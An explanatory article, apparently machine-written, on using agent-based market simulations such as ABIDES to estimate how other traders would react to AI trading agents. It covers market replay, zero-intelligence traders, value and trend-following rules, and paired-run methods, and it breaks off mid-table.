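# Agent-based market models for simulating how other traders react to AI trading agents

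## Why recorded prices cannot show how other traders would react

Agent-based market models are computer simulations in which many separately programmed traders buy and sell an asset among themselves, and their actions determine its price. Researchers and, more recently, central banks use these models to estimate how a market would respond to a new participant, such as an AI trading agent. An AI trading agent is software that chooses its trades with a learned policy or a language model, rather than following a fixed list of instructions as older trading programs do.

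A firm that has built an AI trading agent wants to know how it will affect prices before it trades real money. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, also requires investment firms to have test methods ensuring that a trading algorithm "does not contribute to disorderly trading conditions" and keeps working in a stressed market. The firm must run those tests away from its live trading systems, so it has to establish the agent's effect on the market without trading there.

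Supervisors face the same difficulty with many agents at once. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on simulations to find which features of an agent's design lead to herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will build an agent-based model for this purpose and compare asset managers that follow written rules with those that run on language models.

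### How an order moves a price

According to *Limit Order Books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, which is the exchange's list of waiting orders. A limit order states a quantity and the worst price its owner will accept, and it waits in the book until someone trades with it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades immediately at the best available price. The exchange ranks waiting orders by price, then by arrival time.

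Here is a small invented book for a share that trades at around £10:

| Shares wanted | Bid price | Ask price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £10.00 | £10.02 | 100 |
| 200 | £9.99 | £10.03 | 200 |
| 400 | £9.97 | £10.05 | 300 |

The best bid *b* is £10.00 and the best ask *a* is £10.02. The spread is *a* − *b*, or 2 pence, and the mid price is (*a* + *b*)/2, or £10.01. A market order to sell 300 shares then arrives. It sells 100 shares at £10.00 and 200 at £9.99, which empties both price levels and earns the seller £2,998, about £9.993 a share. The best bid is now £9.97, so the spread widens to 5 pence and the mid price falls by 1.5 pence to £9.995, which could happen without anyone changing their opinion of the company.

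What happens next depends largely on market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. Their main risk is trading with someone who knows more than they do. A market maker has to decide whether to refill the emptied book, and at what price, without knowing why someone sold.

Market impact is the difference between the price after a trade and what the price would have been without it. In the example, the immediate impact is 1.5 pence. Nobody can observe the impact a minute later, because that would require seeing the same market without the sale. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019), a paper introducing a market simulator, illustrates this with an order for a million IBM shares at 10 am on 22 October 2018. A trader cannot observe that day both with and without the order.

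Averaging over thousands of recorded trades does not fully solve this. Prices tend to rise after purchases and fall after sales, and *Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2009) lists three possible reasons. Traders may be good at forecasting, in which case their purchases precede rises without causing them. Other traders may suspect that a buyer has private information and revise their own valuations. Because trading is anonymous, even orders with no information behind them attract some of this suspicion. Finally, the effect may be mechanical, as in the 300-share sale, and would appear even if every order were random. If the correlation comes from skilful forecasting, it does not show what a new trader's orders would cause.

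### Market replay

Market replay, which practitioners also call backtesting, is by far the most prevalent way to test a strategy, according to *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019). The simulator plays back recorded data, and the strategy trades against it. In crude versions, every trade goes through at the last recorded price or at the mid price. Better versions feed the recorded orders and the strategy's own orders into the same matching program, so a large order uses up the waiting orders and trades at worse prices. In both versions, the rest of the recording plays back with its original timing, prices and sizes.

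Suppose that in the recording, someone submitted a bid for 100 shares at £10.00 two seconds after the moment of the 300-share sale. That buyer saw a best bid of £10.00 and joined the queue. In the replay, the tested strategy has just pushed the best bid down to £9.97, but the recorded bid still arrives at £10.00 and the mid price returns to £10.01. A live buyer who saw a best bid of £9.97 would have little reason to offer so much. The strategy's impact seems to vanish within two seconds only because the recorded orders cannot respond to the sale.

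Because recorded prices don't react to a strategy's orders, a strategy that learns from them can learn the wrong behaviour, which is worse than misstating its profit. Suppose the recording contains a morning on which the price climbs 10 pence after some pattern of orders. A learning agent has every reason to buy as many shares as the order book holds whenever it meets that pattern, because the price will climb however much it buys and no seller will raise a price or withdraw. Balch and colleagues warn that an agent trained in replay may come to exploit price histories that would not exist in a market that responded to it. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) studies agents that learn by trying actions and recording the rewards, and reports that those trained without market impact trade unrealistically often and show inflated profits. *Bridging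 the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) points out that replay also makes risk look lower than it is.

Replay is still defensible for a trader who is small enough. *LOB-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for order book simulators, accepts the assumption of no impact for small orders with enough time between them and rejects it for large or frequent ones. The cutoff is mostly a matter of judgement. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026), which tests an order-placing algorithm on a stock-index future, calls the assumption mild when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading volume and strained at 6.9%, but these are its authors' assessments, not measured thresholds. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* and *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (both October 2026) still rely on replay,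 and both acknowledge that the recorded traders do not respond to the agent.

The argument that an agent is too small to matter also applies to only one agent at a time. If a hundred firms deploy similar agents that sell on the same signal, their combined effect may be significant even if each agent's effect is negligible. Breeden is worried about this case.

### How much an unresponsive market leaves out

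Farmer and Zamani, in *Mechanical vs. informational components of price impact*, offer a way to put a number on the omission. The matching rules of an exchange are deterministic: a starting book and a sequence of later orders produce exactly one price. Write Π(*book*, Ω) for the price that results from a book and a sequence of later orders Ω. The mechanical impact of an order is then

Π(book with the order's effect, Ω) − Π(book without it, Ω),

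with the same Ω in both terms. This is the quantity that a careful replay can show, except that replay adds an order to the record and Farmer and Zamani took one away.

They applied the definition to market orders in three heavily traded London shares from 2000 to 2002. For AstraZeneca, average mechanical impact began at about 0.17 of the average spread and faded towards zero. Total impact, which includes the effect of later orders, rose over the next hundred order-book events to slightly more than 0.3 of the spread and appeared to level off there. The other two shares gave similar results.

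The method itself produces this fading, because the two runs differ only in their starting book. Once every order from that book has traded or lapsed, the two prices must coincide. Replay will therefore show no lasting impact from a single trade in any market, even if the real impact lasts. Removing one AstraZeneca order also made the later record inconsistent in about 35% of cases. The remaining sequence contained at least one instruction to cancel an order that was no longer there, and the researchers had to treat such instructions as blanks.

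Other traders' reactions probably explain only part of the gap between 0.17 and 0.3. Farmer and Zamani stress that their data cannot separate orders that a trade provoked from orders that had the same cause as the trade, such as news. Large traders also split their sales into pieces, so some of the later selling probably came from the same seller.

Other traders can also soften a price move. Weber and Rosenow (2003), in *Order book approach to price impact*, studied the ten most traded shares on Island, an electronic trading network for Nasdaq stocks, in 2002. They calculated how far five minutes of market orders would have moved the price if they had traded only against the limit orders already in the average book, and found an impact four times the actual one. The difference came from new limit orders. Close to the best price, the net volume of limit orders arriving in five minutes was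 five times what the average book already held, and rising prices coincided with additional offers to sell.

The London and Island results seem to conflict because they hold different things fixed. Weber and Rosenow compare against an order book that nobody refills, while Farmer and Zamani let new orders keep arriving but don't let them change in response. Together, the results suggest that even the direction of the error depends on which part of the market the tester holds fixed.

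### Three kinds of reaction

"Reaction" covers several things, and a test may not capture all of them. To separate them, suppose that an AI trading agent made the 300-share sale.

The **mechanical reaction** is the change that happens only because the agent's order used up waiting orders or added to them, while everyone else does what they would have done anyway. For example, if the agent's sell order uses up the bids at £10.00 and the next best bid is £9.97, the next person to sell at market receives 3 pence less.

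A **rule-based reaction** comes from traders whose rules stay the same but whose inputs have changed. One program sells 100 shares whenever the mid price drops by more than a penny within a minute. The drop was 1.5 pence, so it sells at £9.97. Another program bids £9.98 whenever the best bid falls below that price, so it now places a bid. Whether the price falls further or recovers depends on which type of program is more common and which is faster. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) makes a similar distinction: an order has a direct impact when it consumes waiting orders and an indirect one when simulated traders respond to the resulting imbalance between buy and sell orders.

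A **strategic reaction** is a change in the rules other traders follow, made because the new trader is present. Suppose the agent sells this way every afternoon. A market maker works out that a first sale of 300 shares usually precedes a second, and that it has been losing money on the shares it bought at £10.00. It rewrites its program to bid lower and for fewer shares in the afternoon. A rival starts selling shortly before the agent's usual hour. The agent now faces a thinner order book than any it saw in testing, even before it places its first order of the day. Strategic reactions can also help the agent, for example if traders conclude that its sales carry no bad news about the company and step in to buy.

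Whether a reaction is rule-based or strategic depends on what one counts as the rule. A trading policy that stopped learning before it entered the market gives a rule-based reaction, however complicated it is, while one that keeps retraining on the new agent's behaviour gives a strategic reaction. Recorded prices contain all three kinds of reaction, but only to the traders who were in the market at the time.

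### Agent-based models and what they can add

An agent-based model (ABM) represents each participant in a system as a separate program and lets the programs interact to produce the overall outcome. In a market ABM, the researcher places the trader being tested among other simulated traders, called background traders. These use the current price to choose their orders, so the market responds when the tested trader moves that price. The researcher can also run the same simulated day with and without the trade and compare the results, which is impossible in a real market.

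Much of financial economics instead uses equilibrium models with one representative investor. Such a model treats the whole market as a single decision-maker and solves for the price at which that investor is content to hold all of the asset. It can explain why risky assets pay more on average. It needs no order book, and because it has only one investor, it cannot show how one trader responds to another.

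Modellers can write any population of traders, so it is hard to know whether theirs resembles a real one. Researchers commonly check for stylised facts, which are statistical regularities that appear in most markets. Examples are heavy tails, where extreme price changes occur far more often than a bell curve would predict, and volatility clustering, where turbulent periods tend to follow turbulent periods and calm periods follow calm ones. Balch and colleagues note that both have emerged from agent-based simulations. This check is useful but doesn't show that the simulated traders react realistically, since a replay of real data has every stylised fact of the day it was recorded and still shows no reaction from anyone. *LOB-Bench* observes that choosing parameters so that an ABM's output matches market data is also notoriously difficult.

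An older objection, which Byrd and colleagues take from the economist Daniel Friedman, is that the traders in a simulation do not choose their strategies; the modeller supplies them. A model of that sort can show mechanical and rule-based reactions and no strategic ones. Some later simulators relax the restriction, for instance by letting traders alter their strategies between runs in the light of earlier success or failure, a development that *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) traces. The kinds of study in the sections that follow differ in how far they go in this direction:

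| Kind of study | Reactions it can show |
|---|---|
| Simulation with fixed rules | Mechanical and rule-based |
| Game-theoretic simulation | All three, but traders choose only among strategies that the modeller listed |
| Learning algorithms | All three, if the other traders go on learning after the new one arrives |
| Language-model traders | Mechanical and rule-based; strategic where the models revise their plans as they trade |
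| Simulators trained on recorded orders | Mechanical and rule-based, as far as past responses are a guide |
| Laboratory markets | All three, from real people in small groups |
| Market records | All three mixed together, and only for traders who have already arrived |

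## How models represent different kinds of market participants

A simulated market can react to an AI trading agent only in the ways its background traders can, so the choice of traders determines much of the result. Most models use the same few types. The simplest is a program that bids at random, which two economists used to test how much a market's behaviour depends on its traders.

### Zero-intelligence traders

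The experiment that Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published in 1993 grew out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, as Sunder (2023) recalls in *The importance of structural rationality*. His students first traded with one another by keyboard, then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program of his, so he and Gode wrote one whose whole strategy was a single line of code.

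Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Six buyers and six sellers trade units of a nameless good. A buyer has a private value *v* for each unit and earns *v* − *p* by buying it at price *p*. A seller has a private cost *c* and earns *p* − *c*. When a bid meets or crosses an ask, the two trade at the price of whichever came first, and all other bids and asks lapse. Gode and Sunder ran this market under five sets of values and costs, with three populations:

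- business students, who traded however they liked;
- unconstrained zero-intelligence traders, which name any whole price from 1 to 200 with equal probability, even one that loses them money;
- constrained zero-intelligence traders, which also name random prices but obey a budget constraint: a buyer never bids more than its value, and a seller never asks less than its cost.

The measure of success was allocative efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 120 and 90, and two sellers have costs of 60 and 100. The best outcome is a single trade between the 120 buyer and the 60 seller, for a gain of 60. If the 90 buyer trades with the 60 seller instead, the gain is 30, and the 120 buyer can still trade with the 100 seller for a gain of 20. Nobody loses money, but the total is only 50, so efficiency is 83%. Unconstrained traders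 can do worse, because the 90 buyer might buy from the 100 seller, for a combined loss of 10.

The students and the constrained random traders reached about 99%. The unconstrained traders reached about 90%, and their prices never settled. The constrained traders' prices moved towards the level at which supply equals demand, though with more scatter than the students' prices. Sunder writes that he and Gode spent months looking for a mistake in their software and found many bugs, none of which changed the result.

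The constrained traders have no memory, ignore everyone else's quotes and don't try to earn more, so their 99% efficiency must come from the auction rules and the budget constraint. Buyers with high values can make higher bids, so they tend to trade before buyers with low values, which is most of what efficiency requires. Efficiency also depends on which other traders are present. Sunder reports that in a simplified market with only one worthwhile trade, expected efficiency drops to about 80% when an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade compete for it.

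Market rules can also change prices while the traders stay the same. Ladley describes a study by Bollerslev and Domowitz (1993), who gave constrained random traders an order book that stored waiting orders. As they increased the book's size from one order to six, prices became less volatile and the spread narrowed.

Skill mattered more for how profits were divided among traders. Over successive days, the students' individual profits moved slightly closer to what theory predicts for each trader, while the random traders' profits did not. The experiment shows that a simulated market can match a real one on an overall measure even though its traders behave nothing like real traders, so such a match doesn't establish that the simulated traders will react realistically.

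### Value traders, trend followers, noise traders and market makers

A value trader compares the price with the asset's fundamental value, meaning its worth according to its future payments, which the modeller sets. In the simplest version, its demand is proportional to the gap:

demand = *k*(*V* − *P*),

where *V* is the fundamental value, *P* the price and *k* the strength of the response. If *V* is £10, *P* is £9.95 and *k* is 2,000 shares per pound, the trader buys 100 shares. When an AI agent's sales push the price down, value traders buy, which softens the fall.

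A trend follower, also called a momentum trader or chartist, buys after a rise and sells after a fall:

demand = *g*(*P*<sub>t</sub> − *P*<sub>t−1</sub>).

Modellers often cap this demand, since a real trader has limited money. Many also replace the last price change with a smoother measure of the trend. In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025), trend followers compare the average price over the last 20 steps with the average over the last 50, and buy when the 20-step average is higher.

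A trader's effect on the price depends on the type of order it places as well as the signal it follows. *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (2023) includes "momentum agents", which place limit orders, and "herding agents", which also watch momentum but place market orders. After a large sale, both would sell, but the herding agents would immediately use up more of the remaining bids and push the price down further.

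Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the price, such as a need for cash. A typical simulated noise trader arrives at a random time and buys or sells with equal probability. In *When Quotes Crumble* (2026), noise traders arrive mostly near the opening and the close, which reproduces the U-shaped pattern of trading volume over a real day. Noise traders give other traders someone to trade with. An AI agent can change the prices they get, but they don't change their behavior in response.

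Market makers are the most elaborate of the standard types because they have to manage an inventory. A market maker that keeps buying from sellers accumulates shares, and it loses money on all of them if the price falls. Fernández Vicente traces most modern rules to a model by Avellaneda and Stoikov, in which the market maker centres its quotes on a "reservation price" instead of the mid price:

*r* = *s* − *qγσ*²(*T* − *t*).

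Here *s* is the mid price, *q* the number of shares held, *γ* the market maker's risk aversion, *σ*² the variance of the price and *T* − *t* the time left in the trading session. Suppose that *γσ*²(*T* − *t*) is one penny per 150 shares, and that the market maker quotes a penny either side of *r*. With no shares and a mid price of £10.01, it bids £10.00 and asks £10.02. If it then buys 300 shares and the mid price doesn't change, *r* falls to £9.99, so it bids £9.98 and asks £10.00. Sellers now find its bid less attractive and buyers find its ask more attractive, which tends to bring its inventory back to zero. Some models add a hard limit on inventory, at which the market maker stops bidding. An AI agent that sells steadily could push several market makers to their limits at once, and the book would then lose its bids while the agent was still selling.

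### Traders who switch between rules

Value traders resist a price move and trend followers extend it, so the outcome depends on how many there are of each. Choi and Choi (2026), in *Agent-Based modeling in financial markets*, give a price equation in the style of Lux and Marchesi (1999):

(*P*<sub>t+1</sub> − *P*<sub>t</sub>)/*P*<sub>t</sub> = *α*[*N*<sub>f</sub>(*V* − *P*<sub>t</sub>) + *N*<sub>c</sub>(*P*<sub>t</sub> − *P*<sub>t−1</sub>)] + noise.

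*N*<sub>f</sub> is the number of value traders, *N*<sub>c</sub> is the number of trend followers, and *α* sets how far the price moves in response to excess demand.

Take a fundamental value of £100, ignore the noise, and let *α* times the price be 0.01. An AI agent's purchase has just raised the price from £100 to £101. With 80 traders of each type, the price falls to £99.24, recovers to £100.55 and settles down within a few more swings. With 43 value traders and 117 trend followers, it climbs to £101.86, drops to £97.29, rises to £103.95 and keeps swinging more widely. The threshold is 100 trend followers. At that number, their orders alone are enough to repeat the last price change in full, so a swing never dies out. (In this linear version the swings would grow without limit, which is another reason to cap trend followers' demand.)

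The numbers of each type need not stay fixed. Brock and Hommes (1998) let traders move towards whichever rule has recently made money. The share of traders who use rule *h* is

*n*<sub>h</sub> = exp(*bU*<sub>h</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*bU*<sub>j</sub>),

where *U*<sub>h</sub> is the rule's past profit, the sum runs over all the rules, and *b* measures how strongly traders respond to profit. Suppose that value trading earned £1 last period and trend following earned £2, and that the market has 160 traders. If *b* is 0, profits make no difference and each rule has 80 users. If *b* is 1, trend following attracts exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1)), or 73%, which is 117 traders. If *b* is 5, it attracts 159 of the 160.

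The unstable example above also had 117 trend followers. Combining the two models is only an illustration, but it shows how a £1 difference in profit can turn a market that absorbs a purchase into one that amplifies it. A high *b* also makes the mix of traders change abruptly. If the two profits swap in the next period, the number of trend followers falls from 159 to 1. Choi and Choi explain that when *b* is high, even a market with two simple rules can produce chaotic prices, which Brock and Hommes called a "rational route to randomness".

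Simulated traders that can switch between trading rules can react strategically to an AI agent in a limited way. If the agent makes trend following unprofitable, the traders using that rule abandon it. But they can only switch to another rule on the modeller's list, and none of those rules involves working out what the agent is doing.

Traders also move between groups in Lux and Marchesi's model, which became well known for the price patterns it produced. The simulated returns had heavy tails and spells of high and low volatility, although the news about fundamental value fed into the model had neither. Choi and Choi report a tail exponent close to 3, as in real markets, which means that a price change twice as large is about eight times as rare. The size of price changes also stays correlated over long periods. In this model, the traders' interaction is enough to produce these stylised facts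 without unusual news.

The Santa Fe artificial stock market, from the same decade, lets traders develop forecasting rules that the modeller never wrote down. Each trader keeps a set of rules, coded as strings of ones and zeros. A rule might predict a rise whenever the price is above its recent average. Periodically, a procedure called a genetic algorithm scores the rules by how accurate they have been, discards poor ones and makes new ones by joining parts of two good rules or flipping a digit at random. Later researchers have used models of this type to explain bubbles and crashes.

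The 1990s models generally left out the exchange. In the equation above, the price moves by formula, and there is no queue of waiting orders for an AI agent to use up, so such a model cannot simulate a mechanical reaction.

### How ABIDES assembles a market

ABIDES, the simulator that Byrd and colleagues introduced in 2019, includes the exchange as a simulated agent that keeps the order book and matches orders. According to *ABIDES-Gym* (2021), traders communicate with the exchange only through messages and must request market data or subscribe to it. The messages imitate two protocols that Nasdaq publishes, OUCH for entering orders and ITCH for market data.

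A central scheduler, the kernel, delivers every message and keeps time to the nanosecond. A trade goes roughly as follows:

1. The kernel wakes a trader, which asks the exchange for the latest price.
2. The request and the reply each take time to travel, depending on how far the trader is from the exchange.
3. The trader makes its decision, and the kernel adds a delay for the computation.
4. The order travels to the exchange and trades against whatever is in the book when it arrives.

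The order book may have changed since step 1, so traders sometimes get a worse price than they expected. The model produces this effect without a separate formula. The computation delay also lets a researcher test whether a slow but accurate AI agent does better than a fast and crude one. *When Quotes Crumble* gives market makers the shortest delays, but other traders can still use up the remaining orders before the market makers restore their quotes.

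ABIDES gives each trader its own stream of random numbers. If all traders shared one stream, each number drawn by an added AI agent would shift the draws of every trader after it, and runs with and without the agent would differ for no economic reason. With separate streams, when researchers repeat a simulated day with the agent added, any change in another trader's behaviour comes from changes in the market.

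**What the traders know about value.** Most ABIDES markets contain a fundamental value that moves at random around a long-run average. Byrd (2019), in *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation*, gives the simplest version:

*r*<sub>t</sub> = max{0, *κr̄* + (1 − *κ*)*r*<sub>t−1</sub> + *u*<sub>t</sub>}.

At each step, the value *r*<sub>t</sub> moves a fraction *κ* of the way back to the average *r̄* and then receives a random shock *u*<sub>t</sub>. Traders don't see the value directly. When a trader wakes up, it gets a reading of the value with random error and averages this with its previous estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If its old estimate is £10.00 with a variance of 1, and the new reading is £10.08 with a variance of 3, the reading gets a weight of one quarter and the new estimate is £10.02.

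The zero-intelligence traders in these simulators use more information than Gode and Sunder's. In Byrd's example, a trader estimates the value at 100 and already owns one unit. A second unit is worth 0.20 less to it, or 99.80. It draws a random profit target, say 0.25, and checks the best offer. If buying at that price would earn at least half of its target, it buys at once. Otherwise, it bids 99.55. A more advanced type, the heuristic belief learning trader, doesn't use a random target. It estimates each possible bid's chance of success from the history of accepted and rejected orders, then chooses the bid with the highest expected profit. For example, it would choose a bid with a 60% chance of earning 0.50 over one with a 90% chance of earning 0.20, because the expected profits are 0.30 and 0.18. Other traders' orders can change these estimates, so the heuristic belief learning trader can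 react to them in a way that the zero-intelligence trader can't.

Both types of trader take their readings from a fundamental value that nothing in the simulated market can affect, not from other people's trades. When an AI agent sells heavily, they keep the same estimate and buy the shares because they look cheap. A simulation full of such traders therefore tends to pull the price back after any trade. Real traders often revise their valuations after a large sale because the seller may know something, so a finding that the agent's impact fades may only reflect the assumption that traders don't learn from each other's trades.

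The first version of ABIDES had a stronger form of the problem. Its background traders received noisy observations of a real share's prices from the day being simulated. This helped the simulation follow that day, but it also pulled the simulated price back towards historical prices that the new trader had not affected.

**A typical population.** *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the simulator's reference configuration, called RMSC-4. Fernández Vicente and *Limited or Biased* (2022), which models investors with human weaknesses, use smaller ones:

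| Study | Noise traders | Value traders | Trend followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* | 1,000 | 102 | 12 |
| Fernández Vicente | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| *Limited or Biased* | 20 | 2 | 2 |

The simulated market also includes market makers. The ratio of trend followers to value traders, which determined whether the swings died out in the earlier example, is about one to nine in the reference configuration and one to one in the other two.

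The number of traders of each type is also a poor guide to their share of activity, because some types trade far more often than others. In *Limited or Biased*, a noise trader acts once a day, a value trader about every three minutes, a trend follower every five minutes and the single market maker every minute. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, the noise traders make up 80% of the participants but account for only about 2% of the times anyone acts, so an AI agent in this market deals mainly with the other five participants.

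### Giving traders preferences and letting them learn the rules

In ABIDES, as in most of the older models, the modeller specifies each trader's behaviour. In a newer approach, the modeller sets only each trader's goal, and the trader learns how to behave through reinforcement learning, by trying actions and keeping those that earn rewards. Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues built a market of this kind in *Emergence from Emergence* (2025), and the group extended the analysis in *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026).

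Each trader receives three traits at random: its aversion to risk, its patience (how much it values future rewards) and how noisy its estimate of the fundamental value is. A single neural network makes the decisions for all traders. Its inputs include the trader's traits, its cash and shares, recent price changes and the state of the order book, and its output is the size and price of an order. The reward rises with the trader's wealth and falls with the riskiness of its holdings, and it falls more steeply for more risk-averse traders.

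After training, patient traders mostly placed orders at favourable prices and waited, while impatient ones accepted poor prices to trade immediately. This closely resembles the division between traders who supply waiting orders and those who trade against them, although the researchers wrote no rule for either role. Traders with noisier information about the fundamental value earned less.

In the 2026 paper, what a trader learned to do depended on who else was in the market as well as on its own preferences. In the original population, where most traders had moderate attitudes to risk, behaviour changed gradually from the least to the most risk-averse. In a second population, trained with the same range of attitudes but more traders at the extremes, behaviour split into two patterns, and traders with intermediate attitudes adopted one or the other. This is a strategic reaction, but to a different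 population rather than to a single newcomer. It also appears only if the traders train again; otherwise their reactions are rule-based, as in ABIDES.

The group compared simulated returns with Japanese share data on four stylised facts. Kurtosis above zero indicates heavy tails. The tail exponent should be about 3. The memory coefficient measures how quickly the correlation between the sizes of price changes fades, and a value between 0 and 1 counts as realistic. The correlation between trading volume and the size of price changes should be positive.

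| Population | Kurtosis | Tail exponent | Memory coefficient | Volume correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 7.79 | 2.96 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Zero-intelligence traders | 1.19 | 3.79 | none | 0.04 |
| Fixed blend of value, trend and noise rules | 6.25 | 3.23 | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| The same rules, with switching | 10.38 | 2.82 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Learned behaviour, identical traits | 12.89 | 3.44 | 1.05 | 0.16 |
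| Learned behaviour, varied traits | 8.65 | 2.99 | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that realism needs both varied preferences and learning. But two populations satisfy all four criteria, and one of them uses hand-written rules with switching. The criteria are also lenient, since a volume correlation of 0.05 passes when the real figure is 0.43. The learned population is closer to the data on three of the four measures, and the switching population is closer on the fourth, the memory coefficient.

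A stricter comparison measures how far the simulated data points would have to move to match the real ones. The learned population does better throughout, with a distance of 0.037 against 0.065 for the overall distribution of returns and 0.10 against 0.26 for the pattern of volatility over time. The gap for returns is about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers also used this distance to choose every model's parameters, so it shows how closely each model can fit the data more than how well it predicts.

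Even when simulated traders learn how to trade, the modeller still shapes their behaviour through the reward. In this model, the reward includes one penalty when the order book is thin and another when the price stays away from fundamental value for long. Real traders don't earn less merely because a share is mispriced. The modellers include the second penalty to teach the simulated traders that prices tend to return to fundamental value, and the simulated prices generally follow that value. An AI agent that pushed the price away from it would again meet traders with a built-in reason to push it back.

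### Whether extra rules explain anything

With so many types of trader available, a modeller can keep adding rules until the output looks right. Much of this freedom is not obvious from the names of the types. Ladley points out that the label "fundamentalist" does not specify how a trader works out the fundamental value, which could come from dividends, company accounts or private information, and that chartist strategies are even more vaguely defined. A modeller who tries enough versions will probably find one that produces heavy tails and clustered volatility. Choi and Choi judge an additional type of trader by whether it changes what the model can explain or only makes the model more complicated.

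One approach is to start with random traders and see how much market behavior they leave unexplained. In an example from Ladley, a price ceiling changes how people trade in laboratory markets even when it is above the price at which they would have traded anyway. Economists had attributed this to traders adjusting their strategies. Gode and Sunder (2004) repeated the experiment with zero-intelligence traders, which have no strategies, and reproduced five of the seven effects.

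Models in which orders are placed at random also fit real data surprisingly well. In *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested such a model on 11 shares on the London Stock Exchange. Using the rates at which orders arrived, the model explained 96% of the variation across shares in the bid-ask spread and 76% of the variation in how fast prices moved about. It had only one free parameter, so tuning cannot explain the fit.

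I find this reply convincing for spreads and much less so for reactions.

The zero-intelligence market in Hashimoto and colleagues' comparison showed no measurable memory in the size of its price changes, so something beyond random orders must produce that memory where it occurs. More importantly, random traders keep placing orders at the same rate whoever joins the market. A model of such traders can show how an AI agent's orders deplete the order book, but the traders cannot sell because the price has fallen, suspect that the agent knows something, or learn to anticipate its next order. A model needs additional rules to represent those responses, and matching the spread or the stylised facts does not establish which rules are right.

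## Adding one trader to a market with fixed rules

Once a modeller has chosen the background traders and their rules, the most direct way to measure a new trader's effect is to run the same market twice, with and without that trader. Both runs use the same random numbers, which ABIDES supports through separate random streams, so any difference between the two price paths must come from the new trader.

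Statisticians call this method common random numbers. Its main benefit is precision. If *A* is the price with the newcomer and *B* the price without it, then

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*).

Suppose the price one minute after an order has a standard deviation of 50 pence in both markets, and the order lowers it by 3 pence on average. With unrelated random numbers, *A* − *B* has a standard deviation of 71 pence. Averaging over 100 pairs of runs gives a standard error of 7 pence, which is too large to detect a 3 pence effect. If shared random numbers produce a correlation of 0.98 between the two prices, the standard deviation of *A* − *B* is 10 pence, and the standard error over 100 pairs is 1 penny.

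The correlation between the two runs in a pair weakens as the simulated day goes on. Once one trader buys in one run but not in the other, later traders see slightly different markets, and these small differences can grow. By the afternoon, the difference between the two runs may be mostly due to chance, so researchers still need to average over many pairs.

A third run can separate the mechanical reaction from the rule-based one. The modeller records every order from the run without the newcomer, then replays them with the newcomer's order added. The difference between the replay and the recorded run is the mechanical reaction, and the rest of the difference between the first two runs is the rule-based reaction.

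### A large order in replay and in a responsive market

Balch and colleagues used paired runs to compare market replay with a market of simulated traders. Their replay used an hour of recorded orders for one share, with about 87,000 order-book events. In each of 200 runs, the tested trader submitted one market order for twice the quantity waiting at the best price. Half of these orders were purchases and half were sales. The mid price jumped and then moved back towards its recorded path. It returned to that path after sales, but had not settled there a minute after purchases.

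The responsive market contained 100 zero-intelligence traders similar to those Byrd describes and ran for 1,000 time steps. At step 200, the newcomer either bought every share offered within 1% of the best price or sold to every bid within 1%. In the control run, the newcomer was present but sent no order. Over 100 pairs of runs, the average price settled at a new level instead of returning to the control path, and it was still there 600 steps after the order.

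This result needs explaining, since the order could not change the fundamental value that the traders were estimating. Balch and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- The newcomer emptied the order book near the best price, so some later orders that would have traded immediately had to wait. This effect is brief, because these traders cancel their old orders each time they wake up.
- The newcomer changed how many shares the others owned. Because these traders value each additional share less, one that has sold a share to the newcomer will bid more for the next.
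- The newcomer changed the best price, and some traders accepted the new one because it earned them enough of their profit target.

Any lasting effect most plausibly comes from the change in ownership, because the newcomer keeps the shares. If so, its size depends on how steeply the modeller makes the value of additional shares decline.

The difference in results also doesn't measure the effect of responsiveness alone, because the replay used real orders and a trade of twice the quantity available at the best price, while the responsive market used artificial traders and a trade that took everything within 1%. Replaying the orders from the artificial market's own control runs would have isolated the effect.

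Balch and colleagues consider the lasting impact closer to existing models of market impact. They acknowledge, though, that nobody can check either result against a real market, and do not conclude that one method is better.

### When the market absorbs or amplifies an order

A market small enough to calculate by hand shows how much a new trader's effect depends on the background traders. The fundamental value and the price both start at 100, and each net unit bought or sold moves the price by 0.1. Ten value traders each demand 0.4 × (100 − price). Ten trend followers each demand *c* times the last price change. The control run has no newcomer, so nobody trades and the price stays at 100.

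A newcomer now makes a single sale of 10 units, and the price falls to 99. In the next period, the value traders buy 4 units in total. If *c* is 0.2, the trend followers sell 2, so the price starts to recover. If *c* is 0.8, they sell 8, and the price falls further.

| Period | Value traders' demand, *c* = 0.2 | Trend followers' demand, *c* = 0.2 | Price, *c* = 0.2 | Value traders' demand, *c* = 0.8 | Trend followers' demand, *c* = 0.8 | Price, *c* = 0.8 |
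|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer sells | 0 | 0 | 99.00 | 0 | 0 | 99.00 |
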